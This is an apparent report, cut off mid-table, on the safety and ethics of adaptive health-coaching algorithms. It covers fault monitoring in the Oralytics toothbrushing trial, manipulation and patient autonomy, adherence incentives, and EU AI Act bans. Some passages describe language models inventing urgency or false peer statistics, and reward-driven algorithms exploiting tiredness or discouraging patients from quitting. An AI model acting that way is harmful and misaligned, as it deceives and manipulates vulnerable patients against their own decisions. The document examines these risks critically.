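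Stopping a coach from agreeing to a harmful goal is harder, because a coach is supposed to support what the patient wants. A man recovering from heart surgery might ask for help to run ten kilometres next week, and an encouraging training plan would probably earn a high rating. A clinician could limit which goals the coach may support, and the coach and patient could not change those limits in conversation. No trial of a coaching programme appears to have tested such limits.

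Language models can also invent urgency, for example by telling Ruth that her physiotherapist is worried about her when nobody has said so. Social comparison carries a similar risk. One template in Hofer and colleagues' study told people that many others in their group were meeting their walking goals, and a model that rewrites such a message may add false details. The researchers instructed their model not to make assumptions unsupported by the data. Helpfulness ratings cannot show whether this worked, because participants could not check what the rest of the group was doing. Reviewers would have to compare the claims in a sample of messages with the programme's records.

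The same instructions told the model not to stray from motivating physical activity. That is sensible for healthy students, but a coach that follows it could miss a warning sign from a heart patient. If she mentions pressure in her chest, the coach needs to stop discussing walking at once. In September 2026, Hims & Hers, an American telehealth company, gave its Hims weight-loss patients access to an existing AI system that is meant to catch such signs. Pennic (2026) explains in *Hims Launches AI-Native Weight Loss Care Platform* that when a patient reports nausea, the system checks for a recent dose increase and earlier symptoms, then offers simple guidance or passes the case to a clinician. The company's account describes how the system should work and does not measure how many serious symptoms it misses.

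Even when a coach detects a warning sign, the handover to a clinician can fail. *Older patients report high satisfaction with AI blood pressure support* (2025) describes an AI voice agent that phoned 2,000 patients, most aged 65 or older, to collect blood pressure readings. The agent immediately alerted clinicians to unsafe readings and to symptoms such as chest pain. Patients were satisfied, and 68% met the standard for blood pressure control, but neither finding shows whether a clinician acted on each alert in time.

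A programme could test this by sending staged symptom reports at random times, including nights and weekends, and recording how long a clinician takes to respond. If a patient reports chest pain, the coach should immediately tell them to call the emergency number, using fixed wording that a clinician has already approved, rather than wait for a clinician to respond.

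## Checking the algorithm while it runs

A programme can pass every test before launch and still go wrong later. A learning algorithm changes its rule with each update, so after six months patients may be getting prompts chosen by a rule nobody has tested. The algorithm also depends on sensors, servers and phones. When one of these fails, the fault can affect today's prompt and the data used to choose later ones.

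### Why a tested system can fail later

Designers can test an algorithm only on the data they have. For Oralytics, the toothbrushing programme, they used data from an earlier study that followed 32 people for 28 days with older versions of the toothbrush and app, according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. Simulations based on such data can show whether an algorithm learns sensibly, but not what happens when a server runs out of memory.

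Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe faults in several programmes they helped to run. The Oralytics toothbrush could not store its own data, so some brushing records were permanently lost when its connection failed. Makers of commercial devices can also change their software without notice. If an update made Ruth's watch count 10% fewer steps, her record would falsely show that she was walking less.

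A learning algorithm can spread such errors. Wrong data change its rule for sending prompts, and the new rule then affects which data it collects. All Oralytics participants shared one rule, so one person's corrupt records could have altered everyone's prompts.

### How Oralytics prepared for faults

The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, after a pilot with ten people. It enrolled 79 people at risk of dental disease from clinics in Los Angeles. Each took part for 70 days, with two decision points a day. About five people joined every two weeks, so roughly 25 were taking part at any time. The algorithm updated its rule every Sunday.

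Trella and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Fidelity* that such a trial needs "algorithm fidelity", meaning that the algorithm must protect participants and keep the data usable for later research. The second requirement is easy to neglect. In one HeartSteps trial, step counts sometimes arrived late, so the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote those estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made its decisions.

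Oralytics had five main safeguards:

- Every morning the system prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. It used current data for that day's two decisions and older data for the following 13 days. After that, each decision point had a 50% chance of a prompt.
- If the system could not build a schedule in this way, it gave every decision point a 50% chance.
- If data were missing or corrupt, the system stored what it had but did not learn from it.
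- The algorithm could not set the chance of a prompt below 20% or above 80%.
- Staff checked every day how many prompts each participant was getting. They were to contact the engineers if someone had received a prompt at all 14 decision points in a week, or at none.

The stored schedules kept prompts going when the servers failed, but they could also continue prompts that should have stopped. A participant's phone collected a new schedule only when she opened the app. If Ruth's walking programme worked this way and her clinician paused it because of chest pain, the old prompts might continue until she next opened the app. In a programme for heart patients, stored exercise prompts should expire after a day or two without contact with the server.

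The 50% rule can also send people too many prompts. For someone whose chance of a prompt had fallen to 20%, it would raise the average from 2.8 prompts a week to seven. But it keeps the choice random, which the researchers' analysis requires. For their walking trial, Liu and colleagues plan instead to keep the last component that passed its checks when a weekly update fails. That preserves more of the personalisation, but a rule that was valid last week can still be wrong for someone who fell ill yesterday. When the system no longer has current information about a heart patient's condition, sending no exercise prompt is safer than either method.

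The weekly prompt count alerted staff but did not cap the number of prompts. Someone who received 13 of a possible 14 prompts would not have triggered an alert, and staff could act on a full 14 only after the last one had gone out. To enforce a maximum, the software has to block the extra prompt before sending it.

### What went wrong in the trial

The team graded faults by colour. A red fault harms participants' experience or makes the data less useful, and needs immediate attention. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or personalising. A green fault must be recorded so that researchers can allow for it in their analysis. The table combines the accounts in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) and Trella and colleagues' later paper on the trial.

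| Fault | Grade | Participants affected | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server crashed twice, for two days each time | Yellow | 23, then 24 | Phones used the last stored schedule | Engineers restarted it |
| The algorithm could not read its database, on three days | Yellow | 1, 1 and 5 | Each decision point had a 50% chance of a prompt | Engineers restarted the database but had not found the cause |
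| App-use data did not arrive for six days | Yellow | 1 | The system did not learn from those days | Engineers made the data requests more efficient |
| App-use data arrived in an unreadable form for two days | Yellow | 1 | The system did not learn from those days | Engineers corrected the format |
| Some phones received blank schedules | Green | Not reported | Some people had no prompts scheduled | Engineers fixed it the next business day |

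The six-day gap shows why testing with a few people is not enough. As more participants joined, the algorithm's requests for data exceeded a limit, and another part of the system stopped responding to them.

The team gave the blank schedules the mildest grade, although this was the only fault in the table that left people with no prompts. Staff found the problem when their dashboard showed that only a few people had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working properly, but the program that collected its schedules did not wait long enough for all of them. The team therefore graded the fault more by its effect on the algorithm and the analysis than by its effect on participants. Programmes would protect patients better if they graded each fault by its effect on patients, whichever component caused it.

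The table omits the biggest loss of data. An engineering problem caused the system to save data incorrectly for seven of the 79 participants, and the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) excludes three more, whose data became corrupt because they had given a usual brushing time between midnight and 4 am. A night worker might well brush then, so this kind of fault can exclude people with unusual routines. Trella and colleagues reported in spring 2024 that the algorithm had caused no red faults. That may be true if the saving error arose outside the algorithm, but losing the data of one participant in eleven would seem to merit a red grade.

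MiWaves, a similar programme that aims to help young adults use less cannabis, had a more worrying fault. On the first day of its trial, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm's list still included them. This mismatch caused the algorithm to assign one participant the decision meant for another. The team graded the fault yellow and fixed it within a day. A misdirected message about cannabis probably did little harm, but a medication programme with the same error could remind a patient to take someone else's tablet.

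### Prompts that came after brushing

The monitoring system raised no alarm about a problem that affected far more prompts. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the programme used those times to schedule prompts for all 70 days. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) later compared the prompts with the toothbrush records of 69 participants.

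The system had sent 3,319 prompts. In 1,808 cases the person also brushed during the same half-day, but in 47.6% of those the brushing came first. About 860 prompts, or a quarter of the total, were therefore too late to affect that brushing. When brushing followed a prompt, the average gap was 2.2 hours. Gullapalli and colleagues state that prompts were scheduled for the usual brushing time, while Trella and colleagues state that they were scheduled for an hour earlier.

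No alarm sounded because the software was working as designed, and the number of prompts would have looked normal to staff. Finding the fault required checking whether the prompts were arriving at useful times.

### The trial's results and its second phase

The researchers planned to test whether a prompt improved the brushing that followed it, but they do not appear to have published that result. Trella and colleagues found evidence that the algorithm had learned when some prompts helped, but this does not show how much prompts helped overall. The trial had no group without the programme, so it cannot show whether Oralytics improved people's brushing or their dental health.

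The second phase does have a control group. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 230 adults from three community dental clinics in California. Everyone gets the electronic toothbrush and standard instructions, and half also get 19 weeks of digital coaching. The main outcome is how closely participants follow the recommended frequency and length of brushing. Tundra Space's copy of the entry lists the trial as enrolling by invitation.

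According to the registry entry, the algorithm will adjust the timing, frequency and content of prompts. Gullapalli and colleagues describe a narrower design, in which each decision point has a fixed 50% chance of a prompt and the algorithm learns only when to send it. If they are right, the second phase will test a coaching package in which only the timing adapts, not the method that the first phase used to decide whether to send a prompt.

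Early data from 20 participants suggest that the timing has improved. Participants brushed within three hours after the scheduled time in 58.8% of cases, compared with an estimated 48.8% had the system used the times they gave at the start. This does not yet show that anyone brushed better. In the first trial's data, the times the system learned worked less well than the stated times for a participant with a very irregular routine.

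### What software checks miss

A check for missing data or too many prompts cannot detect distress or a poorly chosen reward. If every message arrived on time but made the patient feel guilty, the dashboard would look normal. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, which is one reason Zhao recommends monitoring results for separate groups after launch.

The most direct way to find out about burden is to ask patients. To add little to that burden, a programme could ask a random eighth of its patients one question each week, so that each patient is asked about once every two months. With 1,000 patients, that is 125 questions a week. Staff should telephone some of those who do not answer.

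Every prompt should also include a button that pauses the programme for a week. The pause should take effect on the phone, even without a connection, and patients should not have to give a reason. If the number of patients who pause doubles in the week after an update, staff should look at what the update changed.

Results by group need more caution. A programme could compare pauses, injuries and benefits by age, illness, language and phone model, but figures for small groups are erratic. Zhao warns that an uncertain finding of no difference does not show that a programme treats groups equally well.

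For serious harms, clinicians should decide before launch how many events would stop the prompts. Suppose a walking programme has 200 patients with arthritis, and clinicians would expect two injuries a month among them without prompts. The table compares two stopping rules, assuming injuries occur independently.

| Stop exercise prompts for this group after | Chance of a needless stop within a year | Chance of stopping in the first month if injuries triple |
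|---|---|---|
| 5 injuries in a month | 48% | 71% |
| 6 injuries in a month | 18% | 55% |

The stricter rule detects harm sooner but is much more likely to interrupt a safe programme. Clinicians might still prefer it if they can review the injuries within days and a pause would do patients little harm.

Setting the rule in advance matters because staff can find an innocent explanation for almost any single injury. It also helps in clinical trials, where researchers avoid changing an algorithm partway through because changes make the results harder to interpret. If the protocol already states when prompts must stop, staff can protect patients without departing from it.

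### Who answers the alert

Oralytics emailed automatic alerts to the engineers who maintained the algorithm. The six-day gap in one participant's data began on a Saturday, and the blank schedules lasted until the next business day. Such a delay is acceptable in a toothbrushing programme, but not when a patient reports chest pain. A programme for heart patients should send symptom reports to a clinician on duty, separately from software alerts, with a time limit and a second person to contact if the first doesn't respond. Zhao recommends recording response times and warns that staff who get too many alerts may stop paying attention to them.

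Checking the algorithm while it runs gets harder as a programme enrols more patients. If a daily check takes one minute per person, checking 25 participants takes 25 minutes. Checking 10,000 patients would take 167 hours a day, the work of about 21 full-time staff.

Automation saves that time but produces false alarms. MiWaves had automatic alerts for anyone who got prompts at more than 80% of decision points in a week, or at fewer than 20%. With 14 decision points, that means at least 12 prompts or at most two. If each decision point has a 50% chance of a prompt, about 1.3% of patients will cross one of these limits by chance in any week. Among 10,000 patients, that is about 130 false alarms a week.

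MiWaves also had a group-wide alarm that went off if more than 80% of participants got no prompt at a decision point. That would catch a general breakdown but not a fault in one phone model used by 5% of patients, and in a programme with 10,000 patients, such a fault could leave 500 people without prompts. A large programme therefore needs the same check for each phone model and software version.

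A large programme should also release each software change to a few hundred patients first and keep the previous version ready. Zhao recommends a review, a return to an earlier version or a new trial if the patients, data or results change markedly. Someone needs the authority to order a return to the earlier version at a weekend, even if the new one is getting more patients to open the app.

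## When a personalised prompt undermines a patient's autonomy

Monitoring can confirm that a programme sends the prompts its designers intended, but not whether those prompts undermine the patient's autonomy. She might object to a message if she knew how the system had chosen it, even if the message is accurate, well timed and good for her health.

Her objection would concern autonomy, her ability to govern her own choices. Hofmann (2026) gives three conditions for it in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*: the patient understands what she is deciding, is competent to decide, and acts voluntarily. Software can support these conditions, for instance by explaining a treatment clearly, but it can also undermine them by misleading her or steering her without her noticing.

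### When steering becomes manipulation

*Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) argues that institutions may steer people towards choices that make them better off, as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. One example is a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director has to put the food in some order, so she cannot avoid influencing what they choose, and few people would object if she put fruit before dessert.

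This argument applies only partly to prompts, because a programme doesn't have to send any. But once Ruth has asked for reminders, the system has to choose when to send them and how to word them, and any choice will influence her.

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) argues that nudges become far more powerful when they run on data. A speed hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, whereas Google Maps tracks each driver, suggests a route, and suggests another if the driver ignores the first. Yeung calls this continuously updated, personal steering a hypernudge. The system learns from the individual and from everyone else who uses it, and its owner can keep the data for other purposes.

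Yeung develops two objections that critics had raised to ordinary nudges. The first is that the person steering people may have a bad motive. The second is that even well-meant steering is disrespectful if it exploits flaws in people's reasoning. She mainly criticises companies such as Google and Facebook, whose interests may differ from their users' far more than a clinic's differ from its patients'. Still, Ruth's programme works in the way Yeung describes.

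A third account defines manipulation as deliberately hidden influence over someone's decisions. Persuasion offers reasons and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulator keeps the person from knowing, usually by exploiting a weakness, and the worry grows when the influence is closely fitted to that person's own weaknesses. Manipulation can improve a decision. If friends secretly fill a woman's news feed with articles about the calories in alcohol, they manipulate her even though she wanted to drink less. An influence can be open without the person knowing every detail. A warning on a cigarette packet counts as open because smokers understand roughly who put it there and why.

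Suppose Ruth gets this text at seven on a Thursday evening: "A ten-minute walk now would keep your week on track." The table shows how the three accounts apply to different reasons for sending it.

| Why the system sent it | Sunstein and Thaler | Yeung | Hidden-influence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth asked for a text at this time | Acceptable if walking is good for her and she can ignore the text | An ordinary nudge | Not manipulation |
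| The algorithm has learned that she likes to walk on dry Thursdays | Acceptable on the same terms | A hypernudge, which needs a legitimate motive and must not exploit her weaknesses | Not manipulation if she knows that the timing follows her habits |
| The algorithm has learned that she rarely resists after a bad night's sleep | Acceptable on the same terms, though a tired heart patient may be better off resting | A hypernudge that exploits a weakness | Manipulation if the programme deliberately hides the reason |

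The wording is the same in every row, so a clinician who approved the text in advance could not have spotted the problem by reading it.

The last row is also difficult for the hidden-influence account, because the algorithm found the pattern by itself and its designers may not have intended to exploit Ruth's bad nights. Defenders of the account could reply that designers who give sleep data to an algorithm rewarded for steps should expect this result. Klenk instead argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that a manipulator wants a result and does not care whether the other person has a good reason to produce it.

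Klenk's account also covers open pressure, such as a text telling Ruth that her family will be disappointed if she stays at home. But it may be too broad, because a contextual bandit rewarded for steps is indifferent to Ruth's reasons even when it has only learned that she likes dry evenings. Any care for her reasons would have to come from the people who run it, through the messages they approve and the data they let it use.

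### The case for prompting a patient who wants to recover

The best defence of Ruth's programme is that she enrolled in it and wants to recover, but forgets to walk. She usually misses a walk because she loses track of time, for example while reading, rather than because she has decided against it. A prompt then helps her carry out her own decision, and a personalised one does so with fewer interruptions than a reminder every morning. If the programme were switched off, her old habits and comfortable chair would still influence her.

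Sunstein and Thaler describe a similar savings plan, in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises and can leave at any time. Many employees joined and few left. They also describe an employer who enrols every worker in a pension plan unless the worker objects. Both approaches raise savings, but only the workers in the first asked for help. A programme that a patient sought out has a better claim to be acting for her than one her insurer switched on.

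Even a patient who has consented may have agreed to very little. SamenGezond, a Dutch health app, tells users in its privacy policy that it analyses their activity to give advice and to test how well the app works. Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues relied on users' agreement to that policy as consent for their data analysis in *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity*. This seems acceptable for a study that emailed people to ask whether they wanted a different step goal, but it would be a poor basis for working out when each person is least able to refuse a prompt.

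*Algorithmic seduction* (James, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) argues that long terms and conditions turn consent into a formality, because most people do not read or fully understand them. The article is about marketing and presents no new data, but the point applies more strongly to a patient who accepts an app's terms in the week after a heart attack. A clinic could instead show the patient three sample prompts, name the data behind each, and ask for consent again a month later, when the patient knows what the programme is like.

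The rule will also change after she consents. This is not wrong in itself, since Ruth also lets her physiotherapist adjust her exercises without signing a new form each time. But she can ask the physiotherapist why, and she has a fair idea of what the changes will be. Her consent to an adaptive programme covers changes she could have expected, such as moving a prompt from noon to four. The programme should ask again before it uses a new source of data, such as her sleep, or sends a new kind of message, such as one that compares her with other patients, because her original consent does not cover these.

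The defence is weakest when Ruth's goals change. Suppose that in November her sister falls ill, and Ruth decides to spend her evenings with her and walk less until spring. The system records a decline and may look for prompts that reverse it. If it finds one, it puts the goal Ruth had when she enrolled in summer ahead of her considered decision in November.

People sometimes want to be held to an earlier decision. A man giving up smoking, for example, may ask a programme to argue with him when he craves a cigarette. Ruth made no such request. A step count doesn't show whether she has lapsed or changed her mind, so the programme should ask about her goals every month or two and whenever her behaviour shifts for several weeks.

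### When stopping treatment is a choice

Patients also stop taking medicines on purpose. Helen, an invented patient aged 79, takes a statin to lower her cholesterol, and her legs have ached since she started. Suppose the tablets cut her risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next five years from 12% to 9%. Of 100 people like her, three would avoid a heart attack or stroke by taking the tablets, nine would have one anyway, and 88 would not have had one even without the tablets. Helen could reasonably decide that this benefit is not worth five years of aching legs.

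The World Health Organization defines adherence as following recommendations the patient has agreed to, so once Helen no longer agrees to take her medication, missing a dose is not non-adherence. Her electronic pill bottle still records missed doses, though, and an algorithm rewarded for doses taken would keep pressing her to take them. This would be like a doctor phoning her every morning with a new argument, which would plainly be harassment.

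Sunstein and Thaler suggest that people choose better when they have experience and good information. Helen knows more than anyone about the ache in her legs, but she cannot feel whether the statin is preventing a heart attack, and the ache may have another cause. A clinician should offer her one proper conversation about the risks, a lower dose and other drugs. If she still wants to stop taking the statin, the programme should end the prompts for it and record her decision, so that nobody later mistakes it for forgetfulness.

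To do this, the system has to learn why she stopped. A prompt could offer four replies: "I forgot", "I can't get it or can't afford it", "It makes me feel ill" and "I have decided to stop". Only the first calls for more reminders. Cost matters a great deal in the United States. *Redesigning Pharma Adherence Around Patient Behavioral Signals and AI-Native MCP Rails* (Jackson, 2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims that linked higher out-of-pocket costs to lower adherence in most of the cancers it covered. A woman who cannot pay for a drug has not refused it, and a more persuasive message might only lead her to buy it with the money for her electricity bill.

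The option "I have decided to stop" may give patients an easy way to avoid a hard conversation. Some will tap it by mistake or on a bad day, so a clinician should call promptly. Once the patient has heard the dangers of stopping and repeated her decision, that risk does not justify continued prompting. Tuberculosis is different because an untreated patient can infect others. The reason for pressing that patient is other people's safety, and a clinic should say so instead of presenting the pressure as support.

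### Impaired capacity, depression and dependence

A patient has the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a choice. They may have capacity for some decisions but not others. A man with early dementia may understand that a beep means it is time for his tablets, but not that software is analysing how he responds. He can agree to the beep himself, but someone who knows him should help him decide whether to accept the analysis, guided by what he has always cared about. If the algorithm learned that he obeys any message that mentions his daughter, using such messages to prompt him would exploit his condition, even if the tablets were good for him. Fixed reminders are safer in such a case and may work just as well.

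Most people with depression can make their own medical decisions, but the illness can make any effort seem pointless. A woman who stops her antidepressants because "nothing will ever help" may be doing so because of her depression. If she stops because they dull her feelings and she prefers talking therapy, a clinician should take that reason seriously. The pill bottle records the same missed doses in both cases. Software should not try to judge why she stopped, and it should not send her firmer messages while she waits to hear from a clinician.

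James and colleagues propose a general rule that persuasive systems should ease off when people are tired, lonely, stressed or distressed. Applied literally, this would defeat much of the purpose of adaptive programmes, which aim to reach people when a lapse is likely. A smoker, for example, may want a prompt when stressed. A better rule would depend on what the patient asked for. If she requests help during cravings, the programme uses her difficult moments for her own purpose. This rule would still exclude messages timed for when patients are too tired to argue, because patients don't ask for those.

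A patient may also come to depend on the prompts. Hofmann cites evidence that doctors became worse at assessing cancer in colonoscopy after exposure to AI assistance. Patients might similarly lose the habit of remembering their tablets, though the comparison is loose because remembering a tablet is a much simpler skill. This dependence is harmless for someone who is happy to use reminders for life, just as people depend on glasses. Someone who wants to manage alone should be able to ask the programme to gradually skip more prompts and show her how well she manages without them.

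Dependence on the clinic is harder to escape. Ruth may fear that her physiotherapist will think less of her if she turns the prompts off. Hofmann describes a comparable problem in public services, where residents have to accept an automated scheduling system to get benefits. A clinic can reduce the pressure by offering rehabilitation on the same terms to people who decline the programme, and by telling patients this before they decide whether to enrol.

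### Who gains from high adherence

The patient and the organisation behind her prompts often want the same thing. An insurer that pays for hospital care has an interest in preventing Ruth's next heart attack. Their interests differ when a patient would be better off stopping a drug, switching to a cheaper one or leaving the programme.

Medicare's star ratings show how this can happen. Medicare pays private companies to run Medicare Advantage plans for many of its members, rates the plans out of five stars, and pays bonuses to those with at least four. Three adherence measures, for diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol tablets, have long been part of the ratings and have usually carried triple weight. Each is the share of members whose refills covered at least 80% of the days in their treatment period.

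A member who starts the year on a statin can therefore go without a supply for 73 days and still pass. A few well-chosen prompts could keep a member who has missed 60 days by October above the threshold, but one who has missed 74 has already failed for the year. An algorithm built to raise the rating would concentrate on the first member and ignore the second until January, although the second may need more help. If Helen stopped her statin in June after several refills, she would also fail, even if her doctor agreed with her decision. A member who receives automatic refills would pass even if she never took the tablets.

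Drug makers have a simpler interest, because they earn money from each refill and do not usually pay for the patient's later care. Jackson, who leads commercial strategy at Translate Health, proposes that manufacturers use AI to detect the signals patients give before they stop a drug and offer support then. She adds the condition that the industry must decide "who it wants to be to that patient".

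That condition matters because the signal might be a question about side effects. A company could respond by explaining how to manage nausea, or by putting the patient in touch with a clinician who is free to recommend a rival drug. It could also send its most persuasive message just as she is wavering. Either kind of response might appear in the company's reports as "adherence support".

Patients should at least know who pays for the programme and which measure earns the sponsor money. Removing the conflict from the algorithm would be better still. Clinicians with no stake in that measure could choose the algorithm's reward, and a patient's informed decision to stop could count as neither success nor failure. Patients would learn something about whose goal the programme serves if a sponsor objected to the second change.

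### Prompts that make patients think

*Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* (Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 studies published between 2013 and 2023. Autonomy was a concern in 22 of them, consent or transparency in four, fairness in two and the risk of harm in one. Because trials have recorded so little about harm, the last figure is more likely to mean that researchers have neglected the risk than that nudges are safe.

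The review reports a general preference for reflective nudges, which encourage people to deliberate, over automatic ones, which work without much thought. For Ruth, a reflective prompt might read, "You have walked less this week. Is walking still what you want to work on?" An automatic one might add a walk to her calendar, which she would have to delete if she didn't want it.

This preference is much better evidence of what ethicists think than of what patients want or what works. Shang and colleagues summarise it without counting how many of the studies shared it, and most of the studies relied on arguments from principle. The review also has errors that make it harder to trust. Its text lists studies from Brazil, France, Greece and Israel, but its table of the same 23 studies has none from those countries.

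The preference also seems too broad for adherence programmes. If Ruth has decided to take a tablet every morning, reminding her with a plain beep respects her decision, and asking her to reconsider her values each time would soon become tiresome. Reflection is most useful when the programme is about to raise her goal, when her behaviour changes, or when the benefit of a treatment is small enough for reasonable people to disagree.

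### Telling patients how the prompts work

Designers may worry that a nudge will stop working once people know about it. The economist George Loewenstein and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical advance directive, a document that states what care someone would want if they became too ill to speak. The form had a default answer, which still influenced people's choices even though the researchers told them about it. This is encouraging, but people filled in the form once, whereas Ruth may get hundreds of prompts and has time to grow suspicious of them.

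A microrandomised trial could test disclosure by adding a true, one-line reason to a randomly chosen half of the programme's prompts. Researchers would compare the walks that followed prompts with and without a reason, and how patients felt about the messages. "It is dry and you often walk at this time" would probably do little to weaken a prompt's effect. "You slept badly and tend to give in on days like this" might put Ruth off completely. That would be a good result for her, since it would show that the prompt had depended on her not knowing why it was sent.

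A short reason for each prompt is more useful than a long notice at enrolment. But a prompt chosen partly at random does not always have a satisfying reason, and patients can recognise pressure and still find it hard to resist. Yeung argues that individual notice and consent do not resolve the concerns about hypernudges. Patients also need ways to change what the system does.

### Goals that patients choose

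The goal is the most important thing for a patient to control, because every prompt follows from it. In the Dutch app, everyone started with a target of 2,000 steps a day, five days a week. In February 2023, Liu and colleagues emailed 3,800 users to ask whether this target suited them. Of the 1,399 who replied, 230 chose a new goal themselves, 236 asked the algorithm to set one and 933 kept the original. The researchers compared each group with similar users who had not replied or had not received the email.

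Over four weeks, people who set their own goals gained 3,793 steps a week relative to their comparison group, and those who used the algorithm gained 4,315. The two approaches appear to have worked about equally well. But people who kept the old goal also gained 1,759 steps, which suggests that people who answered an email about walking were already more likely to walk more. Subtracting that figure leaves gains of roughly 2,000 steps a week for self-set goals and 2,600 for the algorithm, or about 300 and 370 a day.

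The effects also varied with how active people had been. Among the least active, self-set goals added only 384 steps a week, which could easily be due to chance, while the algorithm's goals added 5,095. Among the most active, self-set goals added 4,266 and the algorithm's goals had no clear effect. People chose their own method, so other differences between the groups may explain this pattern. Still, a clinic should not assume that inactive patients will do best when they set their own targets.

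About half of those who wanted a new goal chose to let the algorithm set it. Handing over a decision can itself be an autonomous choice, as long as the person can take the decision back.

*Automated Personalized Goal Setting for Individual Exercise Behavior* (Caro, 2025) is the protocol for a trial in progress that randomly assigns participants different degrees of this kind of control. The plan is to recruit 500 university students to use an exercise app, Apptivate, for about 40 days. One group chooses among three levels of workout difficulty. A second group gets a recommendation from a contextual bandit algorithm but can pick another level. In the third group, the algorithm sets the level and students cannot change it. Comparing the second and third groups should show how the right to overrule the algorithm affects the number of workouts students complete.

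The main study was due in early 2026, with publication expected late in the year, but its results do not appear to be out yet. The only available findings are from the pilot. In *Evidence-Driven Simulated Data in Reinforcement Learning Training for Personalized mHealth Interventions*, Galgano Cabrera (2025) reports that 252 of 558 students did not complete the first day of exercises and only 50 completed all six days. The app had many technical problems, which may explain some of this. The pilot did not vary how much control students had, so it cannot show whether control helps.

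The main trial may also be hard to interpret. It measures success by whether students complete their workouts, and students who can choose an easy level may complete more workouts while exercising less. A lottery that favours those who complete more consecutive workouts could strengthen the temptation to choose an easy level. The participants are healthy young adults, so even a clear result would not show how much choice suits someone with heart disease.

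### A real off switch

If Ruth lowers her daily limit on prompts from four to one, the system should treat this as an instruction. A system that recorded the change as falling engagement might try to re-engage her.

The same principle applies more strongly when a patient wants to leave the programme. An algorithm that maximises total reward over many months loses all future reward when a patient quits, so maximising reward favours messages that keep her from quitting. Uber drivers who tried to log off could get a notification that demand was high, or that they were only a few dollars short of an arbitrary earnings target. A health programme could similarly tell a patient who tries to quit, "You are two walks away from your best week". Designers can prevent this by keeping the off switch outside the algorithm's control and barring any prompt meant to stop a patient from using it.

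An off switch should work immediately and without questions, like the pause button on each prompt. It should also stop data collection, so that the programme doesn't keep tracking Ruth's sleep out of her sight after the prompts end. She may want to end the prompts but keep sharing her heart rate with her physiotherapist, so the two choices should be separate. Leaving should not affect her appointments or treatment, and if money depends on her staying, she is less free to leave than the switch suggests.

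### Designing programmes with patients

Patients who help design a programme can object to a rule before it affects anyone. They might notice that a message about "your best week" sounds like a reproach, or that the app counts caring for a grandchild as inactivity. But this kind of involvement is often hard to judge from published reports. Guan, Amara and colleagues reviewed 61 adaptive programmes for people aged 10 to 25 in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, and found that reports of how young people had taken part in the design were inconsistent and often sparse. Seven young people co-authored the review, and five more joined a separate discussion of its findings.

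Co-design is prone to bias because people who volunteer for a design panel tend to like the idea of the programme. A panel for Ruth's programme should include patients who quit, patients who declined to join and someone like Helen, who stopped a treatment on purpose. Its members should see both the messages and the rules, including the data behind each decision and the reward. They cannot consent on behalf of other patients, but they can tell the designers which rules they would be angry to discover later, and the designers can remove those rules before launch.

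## What the law requires

Some of the practices that patients would be angry to discover are already illegal. Which ones are illegal depends on the country and on the maker's stated purpose for the programme. Suppose a company wants to sell Ruth's walking programme in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the three, only the EU has a general law on AI. In the US and the UK, the company mainly faces older rules on medical devices, privacy, advertising and payments.

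### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI that manipulate or deceive people, and certain uses that exploit vulnerable people. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added bans on AI-generated sexual images but left these two unchanged.

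A programme breaks the ban on manipulation only if it uses a forbidden technique, seriously distorts someone's decision, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain how the Commission interprets each condition, but courts may disagree.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission reads "purposefully" to include manipulation that a system has learned by itself, so an algorithm that learned how rarely Ruth resists after a bad night could qualify even if its designers never intended this. Manipulation that people notice but cannot resist can also count. Incidental manipulation does not count if the company has taken steps to prevent any likely serious harm.

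The distortion must appreciably impair Ruth's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but the European Commission allows them to consider one individual's reaction when the manipulation is highly personalised. This matters for adaptive programmes because a message fitted to Ruth's weaknesses might have no effect on the average heart patient.

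Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't qualify, but the European Commission also considers how long a harm lasts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether small harms add up. In one of its examples, which is close to Ruth's programme, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses to get them to exercise too much without rest or water, and some could have a heart attack. The chatbot breaks the ban if the provider has not taken proper precautions, even if nobody intended the harm.

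In the European Commission's view, the ban in Article 5 also allows a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit to health outweighs it. Yet smokers cannot judge this influence for themselves, since subliminal techniques are hidden by definition. The ban therefore protects autonomy only when losing autonomy is likely to lead to serious harm.

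The table applies the ban to four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Forbidden technique? | Significant harm likely? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain reminder to take a tablet that a doctor has stopped | No | Yes | No |
| A false claim that the physiotherapist is worried, which gets a fit patient to take a short walk | Yes | No | No |
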